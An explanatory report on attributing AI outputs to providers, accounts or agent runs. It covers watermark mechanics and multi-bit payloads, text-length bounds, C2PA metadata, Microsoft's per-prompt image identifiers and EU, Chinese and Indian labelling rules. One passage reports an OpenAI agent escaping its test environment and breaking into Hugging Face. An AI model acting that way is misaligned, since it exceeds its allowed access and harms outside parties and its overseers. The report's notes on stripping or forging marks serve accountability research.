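# Tracing harmful AI outputs back to specific deployments, instances or customers

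## What does it mean to trace an AI output, and what can carry the trace?

Tracing an AI output means working out which company's model wrote the text, drew the picture or took the action, and then, more specifically, which application, customer account or run of an AI agent was behind it. Researchers call this attribution. Detection means working out only whether a machine made the output. People usually seek attribution after some harm has been done, and the available methods come from statistics, cryptography and ordinary record-keeping.

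Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, describe a bot built on ChatGPT that runs romance scams and tricks people into transferring large sums. Suppose every message carries a hidden mark showing that an AI wrote it. The victims won't check for the mark, and although a messaging platform might check and ban the bot, the scammer would then move to another platform. Once the fraud is discovered, the police or the platform may still have the messages. The bot had to use an account to send its requests to OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. If an investigator could identify that account from the messages, OpenAI could close it and the authorities could pursue whoever holds it.

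Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models, described a real bot of this kind on the messaging app Telegram. It had over 10,000 monthly users, offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ" one. Anthropic found it through a lead from an independent researcher. This case is more complicated than the imagined one because the bot is a business with its own customers. The name on its account would lead to whoever runs the bot, but not yet to the user who was writing to a particular victim.

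### From the provider to the person

The coarsest trace identifies only a provider and its model, as Anthropic's text watermark does. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic can use its key to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a passage, but not whether another company's AI did. This narrows the search to one provider's customers, but there can be a great many of them. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users when Cohen and colleagues wrote.

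A model can also exist in several copies, or instances, such as those a developer licenses to different organisations. Identical copies write alike, so nobody can tell their outputs apart unless someone has given each copy its own mark or logged what each one produced. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark designed for attribution, lists the serving instance among the things an investigator may need to know, along with the requesting user, the time and the model version. One reason it gives is that insiders can misuse a model that an organisation runs privately.

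One copy of a model can serve many deployments, which are the products people use to reach the model. A shop's help-desk chatbot and a homework app may both send requests to the same copy. To tell them apart, the provider has to know which product sent each request.

The account comes next. This is the login or API key (a secret string that a program sends to prove which customer is calling) under which the provider serves someone. The evidence is often split between two companies, because the provider sees the chatbot maker's key, while the chatbot's users log in with the chatbot maker. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, though OpenAI does not require it. The identifier is a scrambled version of the user's name or email address that stays the same from one request to the next. Without it, only the developer's own records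 can link a request to a particular user.

An account may also run many AI agents at once. These are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a browser. If one of them does damage, the account's name does not show which run, on which task, went wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends identifiers fine enough to tell otherwise identical agents apart. Even then, the log may not show where a task began. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A hands a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task.

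The last step of a trace, from an account to a person, depends on evidence from outside the AI system. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) describes a network that used stolen credentials to break into Microsoft customers' AI accounts and sold access to them. The names on those accounts were the victims' names. CyberScoop reported that when Microsoft went to court in December 2024, it could not name any of the ten people it was pursuing and knew them only by their websites and tools. About two months later, it identified four of them. Investigators use financial trails, platform and network records, and court orders to identify the people behind accounts, but they do not always succeed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists banning the accounts as a standard step, but commits to identifying who is behind them only "where the evidence allows".

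### Four carriers

Something has to connect the output to its source, and there are four candidates.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. It survives copying and pasting, and whoever holds the secret key can look for it later without having kept any log. Rewriting a text weakens or destroys its watermark.

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file. The common standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which camera makers also use. Its notes are called Content Credentials. A cryptographic signature lets anyone with the right software check who issued the note. But the note is separate from the picture itself, so converting the file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can remove it, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges.

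A provider's own records can carry the trace without any mark in the content. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a log with the input, output, time, session and account of every call to the model, which is more than any watermark could hold. The difficulty is matching the harm to the right log entry. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI could see that something was wrong in one of its evaluations. But nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations were connected. An archive of everything users ask and receive is also a privacy problem.

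Finally, an agent can present an identifier when it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for unique, verifiable identifiers, linked to credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer, to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authority. This covers actions that leave no text behind, such as making a purchase or deleting a file. However, it works only if someone gives the agent an identifier, and a scammer has an incentive not to.

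### How word choice becomes a watermark

The watermark is the least intuitive of the four because it adds nothing to the text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…", the word "sugary" has almost no chance of coming next. "Overcast" and "grey" both have a good chance, and ordinarily a random number determines which word is chosen.

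The watermark changes where that randomness comes from. In SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published and that Anthropic has adapted, the software works roughly as follows:

1. It combines the secret key with the last few tokens (four, in the published experiments) to make a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can compute again.
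2. From the seed it gives each candidate word a score of 0 or 1. After "today was cold and", the key might give "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. After four other words it might do the reverse.
3. It draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, tossing a coin if they tie.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half. In half of all contexts the two words get the same score, and the key makes no difference. In the other half, the word that scores 1 is chosen unless both draws produce the other word, so it is chosen three times in four. The chosen word therefore has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases (a quarter, when both words score 1, plus half of three quarters, when only one does), compared with 50% without the key. Over many contexts the key favours each word equally often, so "overcast" and "grey" still each appear half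 the time and a reader notices nothing.

To check a suspect text, the detector repeats the same computation. For each word, it rebuilds the seed from the key and the preceding words and looks up the word's score, then it averages the scores over the whole passage. Unmarked text averages near 0.5, and an average well above that, past a threshold fixed in advance, counts as a mark. The detector needs only the text and the key, not the model or the prompt. The real system runs many such contests as a knockout tournament, generally with 30 rounds in the published experiments, to get more evidence from each word, though later rounds add progressively less.

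Other, blunter schemes use the key to pick out a set of words and raise their probabilities. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that this slightly but measurably reduces the quality of the text.

### Why short, factual or exact text carries little mark

Either kind of watermark can only use choices that the model has. Entropy measures this choice. For a single word, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the candidates, where *p* is each candidate's probability. Two equally likely words give one bit of entropy, while a 99% chance of one word and 1% of the other gives about 0.08 bits.

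The mark gets weaker as the next word becomes more predictable. In the two-word contest, the chosen word scores 1 with probability 1/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)/2, where *p* is the model's probability for one of the two words. This is 62.5% for an even choice and 50.5% for the 99-to-1 choice. It is exactly 50% where only one word will do, as after "2 + 2 =", so the key has no effect there. A proofreading job also leaves little room for the mark, because nearly all the words belong to the person who wrote them and only the corrections can carry it.

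Cohen and colleagues argue that no better design can avoid this limit. A sound watermark must not appear in text that the model did not write, such as the Gettysburg Address. A model that correctly answers a request for the Gettysburg Address produces that same text, so its answer must be unmarked.

Length matters because chance also moves the average score. Over 16 even choices, the average for unmarked text typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.125, which is as much as the mark adds. Over 400, it differs by only about 0.025, so the mark stands out. Most word choices in real prose are far from even, so real passages have to be longer than this example suggests.

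Nemecek and colleagues measured the effect with the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. With the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked passages, it caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did barely better than chance on computer code, and between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. They used the simplest scoring rule and the setting that preserves text quality, so a company's own detector may well do better on prose, but it can't detect a watermark in code that is identical with and without one.

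This may get harder as AI advances. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger, more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. The scheme in *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) had the same problem, and did worse on very short texts from some models trained to follow instructions.

### Marks with and without a name in them

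The watermark described so far shows only whether this key was in use. Cryptographers call it zero-bit because it carries no further message. A multi-bit watermark carries a string of bits, the payload, which can stand for an account, a session or a model version. Each added bit doubles the number of possible identities, and 28 bits could give each of those 180 million ChatGPT users a different one.

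One way to encode a payload is to use its bits to select secret keys. Cohen and colleagues' construction has two keys for each position in the payload, one for 0 and one for 1. The software marks the text with the key that matches the account's bit at each position, and an investigator later tries both keys to see which one left a pattern. All these patterns depend on the same limited number of real choices the model makes, so identifying an account takes more text than detecting that a machine wrote it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* that for some watermarks, there is a range of lengths at which a text can be shown to be machine-made but cannot be traced to an account.

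Watermarking can identify customers, so leaving the name out is the provider's decision. The published SynthID-Text has no payload, and Anthropic states that its version identifies no user. But an operator could give every customer a separate zero-bit key and check which one matches an output. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key.

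### Two ways to be wrong

A tracing method can miss the source by naming no one when it should, or make a false accusation by naming someone who had no part in the output. Cohen and colleagues count both as failures. If several users produced the text together, naming one of them is a success, as long as no innocent user is also named.

The culprit wants investigators to miss the source, and can try to remove the pattern by paraphrasing or translating the text. A false accusation also helps the culprit, because it sends investigators elsewhere. Users who pool their outputs may aim for either result. Someone with a grudge may try to frame a rival by forging the rival's mark. A thief can also cause a false accusation without touching the watermark. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which attackers stole a company's API key and used it to run further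 attacks for about three weeks. Even a perfect trace of that activity would have led to the company whose key was stolen.

False accusations can also arise without an attacker. A 1% chance of error may be tolerable when testing whether a machine wrote an essay. But if the same essay is tested against the separate keys of 1,000 customers, with a 1% chance of error each time, about ten innocent customers will match. Li and colleagues divide the error rate they will accept by the number of users, so their method needs much stronger evidence before it names anyone. This makes it more likely to miss the source of a short text, such as a typical scam message.

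## Which services put an identity in their outputs today, and what does the law require?

In August 2026, Anthropic explained its watermark for Claude's text, which does not identify anyone. A week later, software developer Xusheng Li published an analysis of the hidden mark in pictures from two Windows apps, Paint and Photos. That mark contains a different number for every prompt, issued by a Microsoft server. OpenAI, like Anthropic, leaves users' identities out of its marks. European law does not require providers to include identities, though China and India require somewhat more.

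### Claude's watermark

Anthropic chose to leave customers' identities out of its watermark. The company says that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat, but outsiders cannot verify this. The Content Credentials that Claude attaches to files also contain no identifying information.

Almost everything Claude writes carries the watermark. Anthropic lists 19 models that support it, from the old Opus 3 to the current Fable 5.2. It covers Claude's own apps, the developer API, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks among likely words. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with EU law, but applies it worldwide because the company does not yet have a durable way to limit it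 to one region.

Only Anthropic's detector can read the mark, and the detector is in private preview. Regulators, police forces, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can request access, as can some companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. If a police force with access tests the messages from a romance scam and gets a positive result, it knows that Claude probably had a part in them, though Claude may only have translated them. To find the account, the police would still have to ask Anthropic to search its records.

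### Microsoft's numbered pictures

Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, used reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without having its source code. Some newer Windows computers, which Microsoft sells as Copilot+ PCs, can run an image-generating model themselves, so a user might expect the whole process to stay on the machine. It does not. According to Li's analysis and the report of it by CyberInsider, a security news site, Paint works as follows:

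1. The user types a prompt and chooses a style. Before the computer draws anything, Paint sends both to a Microsoft server for moderation.
2. The server returns a revised prompt and two identifiers, one for the prompt and one for the watermark. The watermark identifier is a GUID (globally unique identifier), a 16-byte number from a range so large that no two should ever coincide.
3. The computer generates the picture.
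4. A component called Watermarker.dll adds a fixed byte before the identifier and a check byte after it, which makes 18 bytes, or 144 bits. It then hides these bits in the pixels, placing each one at least three times.
5. Paint writes the same identifier into the file's C2PA metadata.

Users have no setting that turns off the hidden watermark. Paint lets them choose whether to add a visible one, a small Copilot logo in the corner, but the hidden one stays either way. If the software fails to embed the identifier, Paint reports an error instead of showing the picture, although Photos appears to continue without it. Paint also saves AI pictures only in formats that keep the C2PA metadata. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) reports that in a test on a 512-by-512 picture, the watermark changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels (about 74%) without a visible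 difference.

A screenshot removes the metadata, but the number in the pixels may survive. Nobody outside Microsoft has shown how reliably it does. The metadata in one captured file lists the method as "invismark", and *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft watermark of that name and reports recovering over 97% of the hidden bits correctly. But that watermark relies on a neural network, and Li's description of the code in Paint does not establish that Paint uses the same method.

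The identifier is 128 bits long, far more than the word choices in a chat message could encode. A picture has hundreds of thousands of pixels to hide it in, which is one reason a picture's mark can be much more specific than a text's.

### Does Microsoft's number identify a person?

Anyone with suitable software can read the identifier in a picture's metadata, but only Microsoft's records could show which request the picture came from. Every request also gets a new identifier, so an outsider can't use the identifiers to tell that two pictures came from the same person.

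Some press coverage went further. Pixel Magazine's *Microsoft liga marcas de água de IA no Windows à identidade* (2026) said in its headline that Microsoft links the watermarks to users' identities, and Office Watch called the number "a per image and per user tracking tag". A news report that a forum user reposted as *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs* made a weaker claim in its text than in its title, saying that Microsoft could in theory identify users if it associates each prompt with whoever sent it. Li's evidence supports only this conditional claim, because Li could observe what the computer sends, receives and writes into the file, but not what Microsoft's server stores.

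Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* erred in the other direction by stating that the marks only identify pictures in which AI had a role. A mark with only that purpose would not need a new number for every prompt. The numbers may also be there to help recover a picture's Content Credentials. The C2PA standard allows a watermark to hold a reference number, which software can use to find the credentials in an online store after someone has stripped them from the file. Li's findings are consistent with both this purpose and tracing users, and one system could serve both.

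Microsoft has the means to connect a watermark number to an account. Office Watch notes that Paint's image generator requires a Microsoft account and an internet connection, and that Microsoft's support page describes collecting user and device identifiers along with prompts to prevent abuse. Paint also sends the previous prompt's identifier with each new request, so the server can link prompts from the same session. This does not show that Microsoft keeps a table of watermark numbers and accounts. A commenter in the forum thread called Microsoft's policy on keeping and accessing such records the key unanswered issue, and CyberInsider's report includes no reply from the company.

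If Microsoft keeps the link between the number in a Paint picture and the user's account, an investigator with a harmful picture and a court order could identify the account without needing the prompt or knowing when someone made the picture. CyberInsider mentions recent cases in which other identifiers held by Microsoft helped investigators connect online activity to a particular Windows computer. Those identifiers stay with a device permanently, whereas the Paint number belongs to a single request.

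### What OpenAI, Google and others include

OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT and the API. It added SynthID through a partnership with Google. Audio has an inaudible SynthID watermark, and exported PDFs have C2PA metadata. OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora. OpenAI says none of these marks includes details about the user, the organisation or the prompt.

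OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on 5 October 2026. ChatGPT's text carries it only in the EU. API customers anywhere can turn it on, but it is off by default (Hamamoto, 2026, *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*). A scammer who builds a bot on OpenAI's API has no reason to turn it on, so the bot's messages would not even show that OpenAI's model wrote them. The same bot built on a current Claude model would produce watermarked text whether or not the scammer wanted it.

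Where textGrain is on, its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI also translated 500 English prompts into the other 23 official EU languages, and detection at the same 1% error rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI can strengthen the mark for a particular language, and doing so raised detection in the languages that had scored below 60%.

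Anyone can upload a picture, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's public checker. For its text detector, OpenAI currently considers applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study how well such detection works. Anthropic includes law enforcement among the groups that can apply. A customer who turns on textGrain does not get access to the detector, so a company can't use it to check whether a suspicious message came from its own chatbot.

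Google has marked text from its Gemini models with SynthID since 2024, and also uses SynthID for pictures, audio and video. It has released the text version, which has no payload, as open source, so other developers can run it with their own keys. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta uses C2PA metadata in its pictures, audio and video. Microsoft 365 adds information to the metadata of AI-generated pictures, video and audio even when the visible watermark is off.

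ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic and cloned voices, said in January 2023 that it could trace any audio it had generated back to the user. The statement came after people had used its software to imitate celebrities. The company did not say whether the tracing relied on a mark in the sound or on its own records. For an investigator who can get the company's help, the difference may matter only if someone has edited the recording or played it over a telephone line. The altered recording may be hard to match to a log of the original file, and a mark in the sound may or may not have survived.

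### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* quotes the requirement that the method be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider therefore does not break the law just because a determined person can remove its mark. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Hamamoto.

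The Act leaves the choice of technique open. An introductory passage, Recital 133, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints as possible methods. (A fingerprint is a short numerical summary of a finished file, which the provider stores so that it can recognise the file later.) The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in June 2026 gives more detail. The Code is voluntary, but about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was the only major maker of language models that had not signed, according to City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’*. xAI must still comply with the Act.

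Signatories to the Code generally have to combine at least two marking methods. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, explains that if a file format allows metadata, the provider must record there that AI generated the content, and must sign and time-stamp the record. The provider must also embed an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text has no metadata, so it depends on the watermark alone. The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words in English, and snippets of computer code. Many scam messages are shorter than 150 words, so the Code requires no mark on some of the text that investigators would most like to trace.

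Neither Article 50(2) nor the Code requires a mark to identify a user, an account or a particular output. The Code treats logging and fingerprinting as optional additions. It also encourages but does not require signatories to put richer information about a file's origin in the metadata, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. The law firm PLMJ says the Code recommends extra metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data.

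Microsoft's numbering thus goes beyond what the EU asks for. Whether it also conflicts with the Code's advice on personal data depends on records that nobody outside the company has seen. EU data protection law can treat a number as personal data when its holder has the means to connect it to an individual, even if nobody else does. A company that kept no such link could much more easily argue that its numbers are not personal data.

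### What China and India require

China's labelling measures, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Under Article 5, the hidden label must include the fact that the content is synthetic, the name or code of the service provider, and a content number. The measures encourage providers to add a watermark but do not require it. Article 10 prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels.

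The hidden label therefore has to identify the provider and the item, but not the user. Microsoft's design also gives each output a number that the provider may or may not be able to match to an account. Other rules make this match easier in China. Since 2023, regulations on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates or alters media, have required providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish through the service. Under the labelling measures, a provider may supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep logs of who received it for at least six months.

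India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. A service that lets people create synthetic media must label it prominently and, as far as is technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. This identifier is meant to show which intermediary's computer system created or altered the content, so the rules call for tracing to a service rather than to its customer. Services must not let users remove the label or the identifier.

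India's definition of synthetic content covers only audio and visual material that appears real, so it excludes a deceptive chat message. China's measures do cover text, but the metadata is attached to a file and is lost when someone pastes the text into a chat. Neither country's mandatory hidden label would therefore help much with the romance scam. India's rules also require services to warn users that, if they break the law with synthetic content, the service may identify them and disclose their identity to a victim who complains. The service would have to find the name in its own records, because the label does not supply it.

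## How can a watermark name one customer, and how much text does it need?

Anthropic and OpenAI leave customers' identities out of their text watermarks, but researchers have built many watermarks that encode them. How much text is needed to identify a customer depends on how many customers the provider has, how predictable the writing is, and how much risk of accusing the wrong person the investigator will accept. The simplest case is a text produced by one account, without accomplices who could mix in text from theirs.

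### A key for each customer, or a number for each customer

One design gives every customer a separate secret key, and an investigator tries all the keys on a suspect text to see which one matches its watermark.

*SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns a key into a series of target numbers, one for each sentence. The model writes several versions of each sentence, and the software scores them with the help of a second model and keeps the one closest to the target. With 50 versions to choose from, one comes close enough more than 99% of the time, but with ten this falls to 61%. To trace a text, the software scores its sentences and compares the results with the targets for every key. The method doesn't change the model's word probabilities, so it works even with a model that a company can reach only through an API, though the company also has to pay for the versions it discards.

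Trying every key takes time when there are a billion of them, and it also gives chance a billion opportunities to produce a match.

The other design uses one key for everybody and hides the customer's account number in the text as a payload. A billion accounts need a 30-bit payload, since 29 bits allow only about 537 million different numbers and 30 bits allow about 1.07 billion.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, write the number by adapting SynthID-Text's contest between candidate words, in which the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

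1. The key and the preceding words determine which bit of the account number the next word will carry.
2. If that bit is 0, the word with the higher score wins the contest. If it is 1, the word with the lower score wins.
3. To read the number, the software works out which bit each word was carrying and averages the scores of all the words that carried the same bit. A high average means 0 and a low one means 1.

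The software can now read the account number directly instead of testing a billion keys. But 200 tokens shared among 30 bits leave fewer than seven tokens for each bit, and one misread bit gives a different number. That number would probably belong to another account, because a billion accounts use 93% of the 30-bit numbers. A provider can guard against this by making the numbers longer than necessary. If it chose a billion account numbers at random from the 50-bit numbers, a random misreading would match a real account about once in a million times.

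### How much text does it take in theory?

Li and colleagues calculated the minimum length of text needed to identify a customer when the watermark preserves the model's output distribution. This means that each word appears as often, averaged over all possible keys, as it would without the watermark. Identifying one of *N* users takes about log *N* / *h* tokens, where *h* is the entropy per token.

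The text can't be much shorter, because picking one customer out of *N* requires log *N* of information, and this kind of watermark can only use the choices the model already had. A text of *n* tokens contains about *n* × *h* of choice. For a billion customers, log *N* is 30 bits, or 20.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits each). Doubling the number of customers adds only one bit, so going from a million customers to a billion increases the length by half.

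To show that this length is also enough, Li and colleagues use a scheme with a separate key for each user:

1. Each user's key is a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. At each step, the software lays the candidate words end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each word a stretch as long as its probability. It picks the word whose stretch contains the next number on the user's list.
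3. To trace a text, the software rebuilds these stretches and looks for a key whose numbers all land on the words that appear in the text.

A word with a 30% probability occupies 30% of the line, so 30% of keys pick it and the output distribution stays the same. The real author's key always fits the text. An innocent user's key can also fit by luck, and the chance of this equals the probability that the model would write that text.

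### When should the software name someone?

If a text contains 20 points where either of two words was equally likely, and is otherwise completely predictable, the probability of generating it is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Among a billion innocent users, about 1,000 would have a key that fits the text, so a fit is very weak evidence that a particular user generated it.

Li and colleagues' decoder therefore names a user only if the text is improbable enough. The threshold is δ/*N*, where δ is the total risk of a false accusation that the investigator will accept and *N* is the number of users. If the text's probability is below this threshold, the decoder names a user whose key fits. Otherwise the text is too short or too predictable, and the decoder names nobody. Any particular innocent user's key fits a text below the threshold with a probability of less than δ/*N*, so the total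 risk of a false accusation stays below δ. This bound holds however long or predictable the text is.

Suppose a provider has a billion accounts (*N* = 10⁹) and accepts a one-in-a-million risk of naming an innocent customer (δ = 10⁻⁶). The text's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, must then exceed ln(*N*/δ) = ln(10¹⁵), or about 34.5 nats. If the model's writing averages 0.5 nats a token, this takes about 69 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. About 41 of those tokens are needed to single out one account in a billion, and the other 28 to keep the risk of naming an innocent customer to one in a million. Making that risk a thousand times smaller would add only about 14 tokens.

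A rate of 0.5 nats a token is lower than the rates Li and colleagues measured in three small language models, which included about 3.80 for GPT-2 and 2.34 for Qwen2.5. At those two rates, 34.5 nats would take only 9 to 15 tokens. But the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and newer models, so 0.5 is a more cautious assumption for a current chatbot.

Li and colleagues' decoder needs less text because it gives no answer when a text is unusually predictable. A simpler decoder would name anyone whose key fits and rely on the text being long enough to rule out chance matches. A few unusually predictable texts produce most of those matches, so every text has to be longer to make up for them. The simpler decoder needed 1.61 times as much text on GPT-2, 1.60 times on Pythia and 1.57 times on Qwen2.5. At these ratios, the 69 tokens in the example would become about 110.

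All these lengths assume that nobody has edited the text. The decoder needs every number in the key to line up with the right word, so changing a single word makes the real author's key stop fitting. It is an open question whether a decoder that tolerates edits could work with equally short texts. The decoder must also know the probabilities the model gave to each word, which for a chatbot depend on the user's prompt, and search all *N* keys. A real investigation would therefore usually need more text than the formula gives.

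### Machine-made but untraceable

The number of customers doesn't affect whether a provider can detect its own watermark, but it does affect whether the provider can tell which customer generated the text. This is why there is a range of lengths at which a text is provably machine-made but untraceable. For watermarks that use the key to make some words more likely, Li and colleagues proved that no decoder can reliably name the right user within that range, however much computing power it has.

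They also measured the gap with a watermark of this type on GPT-2. The key selected a quarter of the vocabulary at each step. When they checked a marked text with the right key, 62% of its words came from the selected sets, compared with 25% for a wrong key. Detection worked almost every time from about 28 tokens, whatever the number of users. The length needed to identify the right user half the time rose from 16 tokens with 256 users to 61 with 268 million, or about 2.3 tokens for each doubling of the number of users. A 40-token scam message would be long enough to show that the model was involved, but with 268 million customers the software would identify the right one less than half the time.

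A fainter mark makes the gap much wider. In a simulation with only two possible symbols and 4,096 users, the software detected the mark in 99% of texts of 1,400 symbols but identified the right user in only 28%. At 2,200 symbols, it identified the right user in 55%. The proof concerns very large numbers of users. With realistic numbers, accuracy rises gradually as the text gets longer, and there is no exact length at which a text becomes traceable.

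### What have working schemes achieved?

Working schemes need a payload that can be read quickly and survives some editing, so they do not follow Li and colleagues' construction. Most researchers test them on passages of 200 tokens. A payload counts as recovered only if every bit is right. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, recovered a 20-bit payload from 97.6% of such passages, compared with 49.2% for an earlier quick-to-read scheme. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveMark*, reached 32 bits, enough to distinguish over four billion accounts. The table compares these results with two other schemes from 2026.

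| Scheme | Payload in 200 tokens | Recovered from unedited text | Resistance to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 20 bits | 97.6% | Proven to tolerate 17 edits per passage on average |
| Janas and colleagues | 24 bits | 99.8% | Nearly 60% recovered after adding 10% more text in random words (20-bit payload) |
| Guo and colleagues | 36 bits | 91.7% | Proven that errors in each bit fall exponentially with length, if enough of the text survives |
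| Park and colleagues | 32 bits | 89.8% | 86.0% after replacing 10% of tokens with synonyms, 44.2% after 20% (16-bit payload) |

Janas and colleagues get their high recovery rate from a codebook, a secret list that gives each account a 200-bit string in place of its 24-bit number. Each token carries one bit of the string. Any two strings in the list differ in at least 62 places, so the software can still find the right one if it misreads up to 30 bits. To compare strings, it counts how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one into the other. If it compared them place by place, one deleted word would shift all the later bits and make the rest of the string useless.

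The codebook becomes too large as the number of accounts grows. A 24-bit codebook covers 16.8 million accounts, and the software can search it in less than a tenth of a second. A 32-bit version would take up 64 gigabytes even with the shorter, 127-bit strings, and Janas and colleagues found it too resource-intensive to test. They suggest using 256 tokens instead, with 16 bits in each half, which would be enough for a billion accounts.

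The scheme also strongly biases the model's choice of tokens. For each token, the key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the software adds 6 to the model's raw score for every token in the half that represents the correct bit. This multiplies the odds of picking a token from that half by about 400. Janas and colleagues report only a modest effect on the perceived quality of the text, but the output distribution clearly changes. Li and colleagues' formula does not apply to such a scheme, because changing the distribution can create evidence that the model's own choices would not have supplied.

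The watermarks by Guo and colleagues and by Park and colleagues both preserve the model's output distribution, on average over the random values that the key generates. Guo and colleagues arrange words along a line, much as in Li and colleagues' proof, and shift the random number along it by an amount that encodes up to three bits. They skip tokens where the model has little choice. An investigator needs the original model or a smaller one from the same family to read the payload.

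Recovering a whole account number is much harder than reading most of its bits, because a single wrong bit makes the number wrong. Park and colleagues tested an earlier scheme that got 93.2% of the bits right in a 32-bit payload but recovered the entire payload only 20.8% of the time. They spread each bit's evidence over more tokens and added an error-correcting code, which hides 64 bits instead of 32 so that the software can repair mistakes. The code left less evidence for each bit, so the share of bits read correctly fell from 96.7% to 90.5%, but the share of payloads recovered in full rose from 55.9% to 89.8%.

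Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Qu and colleagues reported recovering 98.0% of 16-bit payloads with their scheme, but Park and colleagues got 83.5% from the same scheme using a different model and settings.

It is also unclear how much further such schemes can improve without changing the output distribution. *ArcMark* (2026) treats the model's word probabilities as a source of noise and calculates the most information a watermark could reliably carry. For one simplified class of probabilities, the limit is about 0.28 bits a token, so a 30-bit account number would need at least 108 tokens. Guo and colleagues' scheme carries 36 bits in 200 tokens, or 0.18 bits a token, but this result is for real text, which may offer more or less choice of words than the simplified class.

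### Would these results hold for a real chatbot?

Many of the best results come from base models, which lack the instruction training that tends to make a chatbot's word choices more predictable. When Janas and colleagues put 24 bits into 127 tokens, they recovered at least 97.5% of the payloads from each of four base models, but 61.6% and 76.4% from two instruction-trained models. With 200 tokens, recovery from the instruction-trained models rose to 90.6% and 96.7%.

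Accuracy also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues tested their scheme on an instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 and read 80.0% of the bits correctly in long answers to questions, but only 71.3% in translations and 66.4% in summaries. Guessing would get 50%. A translation or summary has to follow its source, so the model has less freedom to choose its words. At these error rates, reading an account number would take far more text.

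None of these experiments comes close to testing a one-in-a-million risk of false accusation. Janas and colleagues' comparison of models and Park and colleagues' detection tests both allow up to 1% of unmarked texts to pass as marked. That may be good enough for comparing watermarks, but a provider that wanted to close accounts or give names to the police would need a much stricter threshold. It would then need more text to identify a customer, or it would have to accept identifying nobody in more cases.

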